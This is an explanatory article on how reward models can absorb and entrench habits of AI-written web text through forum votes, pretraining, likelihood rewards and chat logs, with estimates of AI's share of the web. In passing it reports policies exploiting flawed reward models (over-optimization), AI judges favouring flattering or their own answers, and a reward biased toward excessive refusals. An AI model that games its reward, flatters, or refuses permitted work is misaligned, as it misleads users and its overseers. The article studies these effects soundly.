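# Feedback loops when reward models learn from text that AI systems wrote

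## What is the feedback loop, and what must a reader know first?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a text and puts out a single number, a score that stands for how good people would judge the text to be. Developers of chatbots use reward models because nobody has a formula for a good answer, and because paying people to grade every draft a chatbot produces in training would cost too much. The language model that they train to produce high-scoring text goes by the name of the policy. Over several generations of models, reward models and policies can come to influence one another in a circle:

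1. A reward model scores text.
2. Developers train a policy to raise that score.
3. People publish what the policy writes, in forum posts, articles and product pages.
4. Developers build a later reward model from a web that now contains this text, and the circle begins again.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews research on predictions that alter what they predict. It uses "feedback loop" for any case in which a model's predictions change its surroundings and, as a result, the data for later training. The effects may appear only after the model has been in use for some time.

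For example, suppose some answers end with a maxim nobody asked for, such as "measure twice, cut once." In the comparisons used to train the first reward model, these answers won slightly more often, perhaps because more careful writers also tended to add maxims. The reward model learns this correlation and gives a small bonus to any text that ends with a maxim. A policy that used to end one answer in ten this way does so more often after training against that score. Users paste its answers into forums, where readers upvote many of them for their content. When developers later collect web text to build a new reward model, a larger share of the well-received answers end with maxims than before, even though readers never cared for the maxims. How the habit changes next depends on whether the new reward model's bonus is larger or smaller than the first.

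### From web text to a score

Language models start with pretraining. Developers take a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjust the model until it predicts well which word or word fragment comes next. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then went on to write about senators, executive orders and internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

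Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one part of that further training. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Each such record is a preference pair. To turn a pile of pairs into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

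The sigmoid function, σ, converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 2 and 1. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to give the choices people made the highest possible probability.

The formula can also convert a preference rate into a score gap. If people chose the answer with the maxim in 60 of 100 otherwise similar pairs, the matching bonus for the maxim is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

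Real reward models do pick up habits of this sort. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset that underlies many open reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which by the same arithmetic is worth less than a fifth of a point. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and compared the reward models' choices with those of a majority of three people. The reward models disagreed with the majority in more than half of the cases for jargon and for vagueness, but in only about 15% for list formatting. The human side of the test was small, with 100 pairs per feature. Still, across the five features, the amount of the feature correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward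 model.

Reward models learn from pretraining text as well as from preference pairs. Developers usually build one by adding a small part that outputs a number to an existing language model, so what that model learned in pretraining carries over. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama-based models ranked words of achievement ("success", "skills") higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words of attachment ("love", "friends") higher. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical preference data. Web text can therefore affect a reward model's scores even if nobody has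 judged that text.

### What the score does to the policy

If training maximized only the reward model's score, the policy could learn to produce odd strings that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. Training then maximizes the average score minus τ times the KL divergence, so a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

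This problem has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in the same notation:

new probability of a text = starting probability × exp(r/τ) / Z.

Z is the sum of the same product over all possible texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution takes this form because the goal can be rearranged into a constant minus τ times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution on the right-hand side. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the goal is highest when the policy matches that distribution. Actual training approximates this ideal policy.

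In the maxim example, the bonus is 0.41, the starting model uses a maxim in 10% of answers, and τ = 0.5. Since exp(0.41/0.5) is about 2.25, answers with a maxim get a weight of 0.10 × 2.25 = 0.225. Answers without one keep their weight of 0.90, so the new share of maxims is 0.225/(0.225 + 0.90), or 20%. With the tighter τ = 1, the share would reach only 14%. With τ = 0.1, it would reach 86%, even though people preferred answers with a maxim by only 60 to 40.

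Under this formula, training reweights what the starting model could already write, so a text with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. The reweighting also compounds from one round to the next. If each new starting model used maxims as often as the previous policy did, and the bonus stayed the same, a second round at τ = 0.5 would raise the share from 20% to 36%, and a third would raise it to 56%. This is an extreme case because it assumes that the policy writes everything on the web.

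Reward over-optimization is the point at which a higher score from the reward model stops meaning better text. It happens because the reward model only approximates what people want. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and found that its scores first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.

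### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Suppose a bank's model estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default. The bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, which makes the payments harder to meet and default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce performativity, the effect that a model in use has on the data that later models learn from. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and crowd onto it.

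The usual response to changing data is to retrain. The bank collects the newest data on defaults, fits a new model, uses it and repeats. Eventually the new model may be identical to the old one, and Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. A stable model may still be a poor one. The bank's records would show that the people it charged high rates did default more often, but not what those people would have done at a lower rate. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers in *Performative Prediction*, a later survey of the field.

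Reward models fit the same pattern as the bank, but with more steps in between. The score shapes a policy, the policy's text reaches the web, and the next round of data comes from the web. To judge where such a loop is heading, we need something outside it for comparison. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) splits what a model learns from into a part that no deployed model influences and a part that returns the deployed model's own output. For reward models, the uninfluenced part is people's own judgement, the human signal.

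The loop *converges* if each new reward model differs less from the one before it, until retraining changes nothing. For example, the bonus for a maxim might fall from 0.40 to 0.20 to 0.10 and continue toward zero, which is the correct value if readers are indifferent to maxims. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss meets certain conditions and the model's effect on the data is weak enough.

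The loop *drifts* if the scores keep changing even though what people want has not. The scores might keep rising, for example from 0.40 to 0.50 to 0.63, or they might rise in one round and fall in the next.

A loop *entrenches* a quirk if the reward model's bonus for it stays above what the human signal supports long after the lopsided batch of comparisons that caused the bonus has dropped out of the data. A loop can converge and entrench a quirk at the same time, so a reward model that has stopped changing may still give the quirk too large a bonus.

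### Who wrote the text, and who judged it

"AI-generated training data" can mean that an AI system wrote the text or that an AI system decided which text was good, and either can be true without the other. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, describes RLHF as having people rate answers written by either people or language models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) covers many studies in which language models do the rating.

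| | People judged it | An AI system judged it |
|---|---|---|
| **People wrote the text** | Readers vote on answers that other people wrote on a forum | A language model picks the better of two essays by students |
| **An AI system wrote the text** | Annotators choose between two answers from a chatbot, as is common in RLHF | A language model chooses which of two chatbot answers better fits a written principle, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI |

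Only the cells with an AI judge feed a model's own taste back to it, where taste means the pattern in what the model scores highly. The effect is most direct when the judge is the model itself or a closely related model. When a language model grades students' essays, people wrote every word, but the essays that match the judge's taste still score highest. Its taste may have shaped both the writing and the scores when it grades chatbot answers. Lambert cites research in which language models favoured their own answers over those of other models.

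When human judges compare chatbot text, the chatbot's habit still comes back in that text, but the approval has to come from people. They can't withhold it when both answers in a pair show the habit. If both end with a maxim, for example, the bonus for maxims cancels out of r(A) − r(B), and the choice carries no information about maxims, whatever the annotator thinks of them. Human judges can therefore correct a habit only while the policy still produces some answers without it.

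AI judges depart from human taste more on some features than on others. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models acting as judges picked the more flattering of two answers roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise but more bias. Bias is worse in a feedback loop because noise tends to average out over many comparisons, while a consistent bias can recur in every round. But AI data are much cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent.

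Reward models often combine data from several cells. The one behind Constitutional AI, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. On the open web, it may be unclear which cell an example belongs to. A forum answer with forty upvotes looks like human text with human approval, but its author could have pasted it from a chatbot and received the same votes.

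## How does text on the web become a reward?

The forum answer with forty upvotes can reach a later reward model in three ways. Developers can treat its votes as judgements, pretrain a language model on it and then turn that model into a reward model, or reward a policy for writing text that resembles the answer, without using anyone's judgement of it. Companies that run chatbots can also use logs of what users wrote back, which may never appear on the public web. AI-written text can enter by all four routes, but they differ in how much of the text is AI-written and how much human judgement comes between the text and the score.

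### Votes on public forums

A forum question often attracts several answers with different numbers of votes, so any two of them form a preference pair that nobody had to pay for. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Askell and colleagues (2021), who first trained reward models on forum pairs, then on a smaller and more expensive set of human comparisons. The first round of training helped the reward models learn more from the human comparisons, although the test used only about 5,000 of them.

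Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University collected posts from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. For each question, they randomly drew two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and counted the one with more as the winner. They first trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each forum. On RewardBench, a test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers, the model scored 84.4 when trained on StackExchange pairs, 77.0 on Reddit pairs and 69.0 on Quora pairs. Training on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave a score of 83.3, though the test also covers ordinary chat and safety.

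The team then trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting planted flaws, such as a factual error or a fluent answer to the wrong question. Only the 72-billion-parameter model got consistently better at picking the correct answer in mathematics, coding and science, and the smallest model did not improve at all on these tasks. More data did not improve agreement with people's subjective choices at any model size.

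Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of that last result. StackExchange voters somewhat favoured longer answers, but the reward models favoured them more strongly. Early in training, the models picked the winning answer in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. Larger models and more data narrowed this gap, and the answers that the reward models picked from a batch of 256 became shorter as training went on. However, the models still relied on style more than the voters did.

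A vote covers the whole answer, so a reward model trained on votes can reward a feature of AI writing that readers don't care about. Suppose chatbots wrote 30% of all answers, and half of their answers end with a maxim, compared with 10% of human answers. Readers are indifferent to the maxims, but the chatbot answers have better content and win 60% of the time against human ones. Among pairs where only one answer has a maxim, that answer wins about 55% of the time, because a chatbot is more likely to have written it. The reward model would then add about 0.20 points for a maxim. If the chatbot answers had worse content and lost 60% of the time, it would subtract about 0.20 points instead.

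A reward model that measured content perfectly would give no credit for maxims. The *WorldPM* results suggest that large models trained on many pairs come closer to this than small ones. They also suggest that reward models tend to give easily visible features that correlate with votes more weight than the voters did.

A commercial developer has already used forum votes in training. The Qwen team built reward models for its own RLHF work from its vote-trained model and reported gains of 4% to 8% on in-house evaluations. In the published tests, the benefit was usually larger when human comparisons were scarce. For example, on one test of resistance to misleading answers, starting from the vote-trained 7-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 78.9% to 86.6% with 7,000 comparisons, but only from 83.4% to 85.7% with 800,000.

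### The pretrained model underneath

The best evidence that leanings from pretraining reach a reward model's scores comes from Christian and colleagues, who found that Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models score answers differently. They asked questions that call for one word and had each reward model score every item in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, most of the same researchers had asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

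The 2026 study used 54 wordings of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever. Its word lists, compiled by psychologists, covered two broad kinds of value, agency (success, ability, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the rankings depended on the question and not just on how familiar the words were. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. With bell-shaped distributions, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

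The researchers then checked whether the same pattern existed before any reward training. They looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns as answers, and found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

Training on preference data can shrink such a tendency, but even 100,000 preference pairs may not remove it. Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical settings. In a run with about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early on and then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through. Across runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, it took around 100,000 to bring the two models close together. Reward models built on Qwen leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma ones, and 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either family.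 A striking gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That case is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because those researchers had added a term to keep the language model's writing ability intact, which may have preserved its leanings as well.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of AI-written text, because Llama and Gemma differ in much besides their data. A cleaner test would pretrain two copies of one model, one with AI text and one without, and then fit both to the same preference pairs. The study does show that tendencies from pretraining can persist through training on tens of thousands of human comparisons. A habit that AI text had made more common on the web could persist too, especially if the comparisons contained little information about it. They would probably contain less about the use of maxims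 than about freedom and love, because people have views on those topics, while few annotators will ever compare two answers that differ only in a maxim.

The policy usually starts from a pretrained model too, so it can pick up the same habit from both pretraining and the reward. Under the formula for the ideal policy, the log-odds of a maxim after training equal its log-odds in the starting model plus the bonus divided by τ. More maxims in the pretraining text would raise the starting log-odds and could also raise the bonus. A larger τ limits only the effect of the bonus.

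### Likelihood used as a reward

Developers can also derive a reward from the text itself. A language model trained to predict the next word imitates whoever wrote its training text. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that observed behaviour would maximize. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) connected the two methods and extracted rewards from example texts that no one had compared or rated.

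The basic calculation runs the formula for the ideal policy backwards. Call the starting model's probability for an answer π₁ and the trained model's π₂. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward r gives

r = τ × log(π₂/π₁) + τ × log Z.

Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. The difference between two models' log-probabilities is therefore a reward model, up to the factor τ, and is called the implicit reward.

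In the maxim example, training with τ = 0.5 raised the share of maxims from 10% to 20%. The odds rose from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, whose natural logarithm is 0.81. Multiplying that by τ gives 0.41, the bonus in the first reward model. The calculation therefore recovers the reward that shaped the policy, including its mistake of favoring maxims when readers are actually indifferent to them.

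The same formula works for two models with no common history, as long as each gives some probability to the answers. Christian and colleagues used it to calculate the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Raw log-ratios can be very large for odd strings that neither model would write, so the researchers weighted each one by the average of the two models' probabilities. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, above only a piece of formatting. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

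Experiments with known rewards confirm that a policy's text reveals what it was trained for. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to avoid toxic language, then estimated the reward from their outputs. The estimated rewards predicted human labels with up to about 85% accuracy, and new models trained on them matched or outperformed models trained on the original reward. The estimate is not unique, because several rewards can lead to the same policy.

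In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reconstructed reward also reproduces the original's flaws. Without showing a network the original reward, they trained it to pick out the tuned model's answer from a set otherwise written by the baseline model. In three setups, including one with a bias towards length and one with excessive refusals, the network's scores correlated with the original reward at 0.89 or higher. Policies trained on the reconstructed reward roughly tied with the original policies in direct comparison.

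A developer who scrapes the web can get a reward from a single model, without labeled answers from two models to the same prompts. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the scores a language model uses to choose its next word already solve an inverse reinforcement learning problem. For a whole answer, the reward is a constant times the answer's log-probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The more often a kind of answer occurs in the training text, the higher its reward. The paper reports better results with this reward than with language models as judges, and in some cases better than with reward models trained on human preferences.

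Li and colleagues also proved that this reward approximates the preferences of whoever wrote the text. The proof assumes that the writer was already maximizing some reward while keeping some randomness. This is close to a literal description of a policy trained on a reward model, but a rough idealization of people on the web, who write for all sorts of reasons. The error bound grows with the length of the answer. If the model's log-probabilities are off by up to 0.01 per token (a word or word fragment), the bound for a 500-token answer is 2.5, which guarantees nothing because the quantity it bounds can't exceed 1.

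AI text would change such a reward even if nobody upvoted anything. If a trained policy wrote all the text, the log-odds of a maxim would rise by the full 0.81, which is the bonus divided by τ. If the policy wrote 30% of the text and people wrote the rest, with maxims in 10% of their answers, maxims would appear in 13% of all answers and their log-odds would rise by about 0.30.

Yet a maxim would still score lower than its absence, because likelihood rewards whatever is common and most answers don't have one. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) analyses this problem as triviality bias. With log-probability as the only goal, the best policy always writes the most probable text. If a penalty with τ = 1 instead holds the policy to the same model that supplies the reward, the formula squares each probability and rescales them to sum to 1. Treating "maxim or no maxim" as a single choice,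 a habit found in 10% of answers would fall to about 1%, while one found in 60% would rise to 69%. The reward therefore suppresses a quirk found in fewer than half of answers and strengthens one found in more than half. The implicit reward from two models has no such threshold, because dividing by π₁ removes the penalty on rarity.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect log-probability rewards to pick up verbal habits. The researchers trained two kinds of reward model on the same preference pairs. One had the usual added part that outputs a number, and the other computed its score from log-probabilities. The log-probability model relied more on the particular words in an answer and usually did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. It did as well or better on unfamiliar subjects,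 such as mathematics and code. So the weakness concerns wording in particular, which includes stock phrases.

### Web text as an answer key

Some recent methods reward a model for predicting existing text. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, had a 14-billion-parameter model reason about a passage before predicting how it continues. The model got a reward of 1 if its prediction matched the original and 0 otherwise. On the hardest positions, accuracy rose to 23.8%, from 20.4% for the starting model's ordinary predictions. The researchers present this as a way to use web text in general, but they trained the model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) similarly uses the next segment of unlabelled text as the correct answer, and *RLP* (2025) rewards reasoning that helps to predict the text,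 whether it comes from academic papers or a web crawl.

Dong and colleagues argue that a fixed matching rule leaves less room for exploiting a flawed reward model. That is plausible, but the rule treats the corpus as correct, whoever wrote it. It also rewards predicting the most common continuation. If 60% of passages continue one way and 40% another, always predicting the first gets an average reward of 0.60, while predicting each as often as it occurs gets only 0.52. If chatbots have made a phrase the usual continuation, the rule would score it as correct most of the time.

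Other methods train a separate reward model by contrasting real text with other text, and their exposure to AI text depends heavily on what that other text is. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut mathematical web pages into beginnings and continuations. For each beginning, the true continuation counted as the winner and continuations from elsewhere in the same batch as losers. Training on 11 million tokens of text, with no human labels, raised accuracy on the second version of RewardBench by up to 7.7 points on average, and by 5.4 on its safety questions. Cutting in mid-sentence worked far better than cutting between sentences, which gained only 0.8 points. The researchers attribute the difference to mid-sentence cuts leaving more neighbouring passages in a batch, which made the wrong continuations harder to rule out.

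In this setup, every continuation serves once as the winner and, with the same total weight, as a loser for the other beginnings. A fixed bonus for maxims would do as much harm as good, so training does not produce one. The reward model can learn which continuations go with which beginnings, so AI text would affect rewards mainly through how it is paired. If more and more pages consisted of a person's question followed by a chatbot's answer, a chatbot's style would start to score well after a person's question.

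*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) applies a similar contrast to pictures. Its reward model learns to score a caption from the web above an altered copy. Any style that the two share cancels out, and the choice of alterations determines what the model learns. Two versions trained on separate halves of the alterations tied on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging whether captions mention things that aren't in the picture. Training always treats the original caption as the better one, so if an AI system wrote it and invented an object, the reward model would learn to reward that mistake.

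In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a reward model that measures how much one policy differs from another. Training then moves a policy towards a chosen target. If the target is a language model, the reward partly measures how closely the trained policy matches that model's quirks.

### Logs of conversations with chatbots

When a chatbot gets something wrong, the user often says so in the next message. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such reactions from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and language models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

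To turn these reactions into training data, the researchers had an open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort them into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. They counted a relevant follow-up question as mild approval and discarded the neutral middle level. That left about 186,000 labeled answers. The reward model learned to predict the label on a scale from 1 to 4, without preference pairs.

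The larger of their two models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0 on RewardBench, below the 95.1 of the best conventional model in the comparison. But on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7, compared with 62.8 for the best conventional model. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long, wrong answers even when they look polished. Reactions from ten times as many users produced better reward models for the same amount of data.

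The team had to correct some of the human reactions, because users often complained when a chatbot properly refused a dangerous request. It found and fixed 572 such cases. Without these corrections, the smaller model's accuracy at recognizing proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A few hundred consistently wrong labels out of 186,000 could therefore determine how the reward model scored a whole class of answers.

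A chatbot wrote every answer in these logs, so the AI share λ is 1 from the start. The judgement still begins with a person. An AI system interprets it, but is asked what the user felt, not which answer it would choose itself. The main weakness is that users rarely comment on small things. A reader who finds a closing maxim mildly tiresome will probably ask the next question without mentioning it, and if that question is on a new subject, the pipeline discards the reaction as neutral. The reward model then learns about maxims mostly from how users react to the rest of the answers that contain them. If a newer chatbot gives better answers and also uses more maxims, its satisfied users will seem to approve of both.

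Clicks and copies are more plentiful than comments but harder to interpret. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a copy as the product of two factors, the user's satisfaction with the answer and the user's inclination to act on it. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with factual answers and 60% with casual conversation, but half of the satisfied users copy a factual answer and only 5% copy a casual one. The copy rates are then 30% and 3%, so a reward model that treated copying as approval would badly underrate casual conversation. The proposed method estimates the two factors separately. Without such a correction, any feature that made an answer easier to copy would be rewarded, even if users liked the answer no better. The method recovered preferences well in tests on three datasets, but the researchers had simulated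 the users' behaviour, so its performance on real logs is still unknown.

### How directly AI text enters each route

The table lists the routes in order, starting with the one that AI text enters most directly.

| Route | Share of the text that AI systems wrote | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | All the scored answers | Users' reactions, often as an AI system classifies them |
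| Likelihood and matching | The AI share of the chosen corpus | How common a text is, or how well it fits its context |
| Forum votes | The AI share of the forum's answers | Readers' votes on whole answers |
| Pretrained model underneath | The AI share of the pretraining text | Preference pairs, on top of leanings from pretraining |

Likelihood ranks above forum votes because AI text can change a likelihood-based reward without anyone approving the text. The pretrained model ranks last because preference pairs can override part of what the reward model inherits from it, though Christian and colleagues' results show that this may take a great many pairs.

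Ranking the routes by how little human judgement they contain would change the order. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) classifies rewards by the source of their standard, separating those that reuse human judgements from those that rely on a model's own probabilities. On that measure, likelihood would come first. Conversation logs would drop well down the list because they include people's reactions to the answers, even though people wrote none of the answers. A developer can also limit the damage on the likelihood route by choosing an older or cleaner corpus, whereas conversation logs consist of chatbot answers by definition. For the other three routes, the size of the effect depends on how much of the available text AI systems have written.

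## How much of the web is written by AI, and how does that text differ?

In the summer of 2026, two research teams sampled the same web archive about a month apart and ran the same AI detector. One found signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages, while the other estimated 33% for English pages and 24% for all pages. A third team had already reported 35% for new websites in mid-2025. The estimates differ partly because the teams counted different pages and partly because they treated the detector's mistakes differently. Both choices affect what value to expect for λ, the AI share of the training text.

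### Two estimates from one archive

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's repeated snapshots of the public web and a main source of pretraining text. They drew 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, and counted every page that the detector Open Pangram scored at 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). In July 2026, that was 10% of the sample. According to Pew's methodology, the detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release, so a small part of the 10% is human text.

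Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots, the last from August 2026. They counted a page if a language model had written or edited its text, and they corrected for the detector's errors. The idea behind the correction is simple. Suppose the true AI share is p, and the detector catches a share c of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human pages. It then flags

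p × c + (1 − p) × f

of all pages, and solving for p gives (flagged share − f) / (c − f). Visokay and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version, with a second detector for English pages and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They measured f on snapshots from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web, and c on collections of text whose origin was known. Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text.

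Missed AI text explains only a little of the gap between the studies. With c = 0.72 and f = 0.01, the formula raises Pew's 10% to about 13%, still far below the 33% for English pages. Different cutoffs probably explain some of the rest. Pew's team chose a cutoff that reproduced the results of Pangram's commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues used a setting that flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, so it was probably looser and caught more lightly edited text. They also reduced each page to its main text and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters.

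The margin given for the 24% estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks too narrow because it covers only the errors that were modeled. On non-English text, for example, Open Pangram detected 36% of the AI writing in a test set produced by models from 2023. If it detects more of what current models write, correcting for the 2023 miss rate makes the estimate too high. Other assumptions lower the estimate, such as counting any AI text from before 2022 as a false alarm. For English pages, an AI-written share between a tenth and a third seems plausible.

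The studies agree more closely on the trend. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Pew's uncorrected figures for .com pages also rose faster over time, by 1.7 points between the first halves of 2024 and 2025 and by 3.9 points over the following year.

### Existing pages and new pages

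Both totals cover a whole snapshot, including pages that people wrote long before chatbots existed. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured new text instead. They sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran Pangram's commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each English page. By mid-2025, the detector classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

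Pew also reports 35%, for pages in its July 2026 sample that carry a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The two figures support each other less than they seem to, because Pew's averages over more than three and a half years of publishing, while Dolezal and colleagues' describes new sites at one point in time. If AI use has grown throughout, Pew's average would imply a current share well above 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they are not a random selection. The two studies also used detectors from the same company, so they may share the same errors.

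Pew's two figures are consistent if about 26% of the pages in the July snapshot date from after ChatGPT's release, since 0.26 × 35% + 0.74 × 1% is about 10%.

The AI share of new pages determines where the total AI share is heading. Suppose that new pages make up a quarter of each year's snapshot and that AI systems write 35% of them. Each year the total then moves a quarter of the way towards 35%, from 10% to 16% and then to 21%. The yearly rise shrinks as the gap closes. The rise can therefore speed up, as both Common Crawl studies found, only if AI systems write a growing share of new pages, pages are replaced faster, or AI systems rewrite old pages. That acceleration is hard to reconcile with an analysis by the search-marketing firm Graphite, cited by Visokay and colleagues, which found that the AI share of new English articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. But Graphite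 counted only articles, and much of the recent growth may have come from other pages, such as those of small businesses.

For a developer who pretrains on a whole crawl, the relevant figure is the AI share of all existing pages. Mixing in older snapshots lowers it further. If the 24% estimate is right, an equal mix of text from a 2021 snapshot and the August 2026 one would be about 12% AI-written. The AI share of new pages matters for training sets made of recent material, such as this year's forum answers or text added to bring a model up to date.

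All of these figures count pages, but a model learns from words. A page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished is counted as entirely AI-written, so λ could be lower than the share of pages suggests. It could also be higher if AI pages are longer than average.

### Which parts of the web have the most AI text

The two Common Crawl studies disagree about levels by domain type but produce the same ranking.

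| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In both, the share on .com pages is about twice that on .org pages. After Visokay and colleagues adjusted for language, page length and how well connected the sites are, the gap between .com and .gov narrowed from 23.6 to 18.9 points.

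AI text is also more common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by PageRank, a score that is high when many important sites link to a domain. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes Harvard, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier, which includes dog walkers, roofing contractors and hair salons. The two lowest tiers contained 70.5% of pages and accounted for 78.8% of the growth since the end of 2021.

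A developer's choice of sources can therefore change λ by a factor of two or more, even if the developer doesn't try to detect AI text. Favouring well-linked sites would lower λ, while keeping only English pages would raise it, since the estimate for pages with no English is 17%.

### Forums whose votes can train reward models

Wang and colleagues' forum pairs came from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, and the share of AI-written text varies widely between such sites. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, 2024) trained a detector on text from 12 language models and applied it to about 2.4 million posts. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share it flagged as AI-written rose from 2% to 39% of answers on Quora and from 2% to 37% of articles on Medium, a blogging site. Among Reddit comments, it rose only from 1.3% to 2.5%. The detector wrongly flagged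 between 1% and 2% of older human posts, so most of the Reddit figure could be error.

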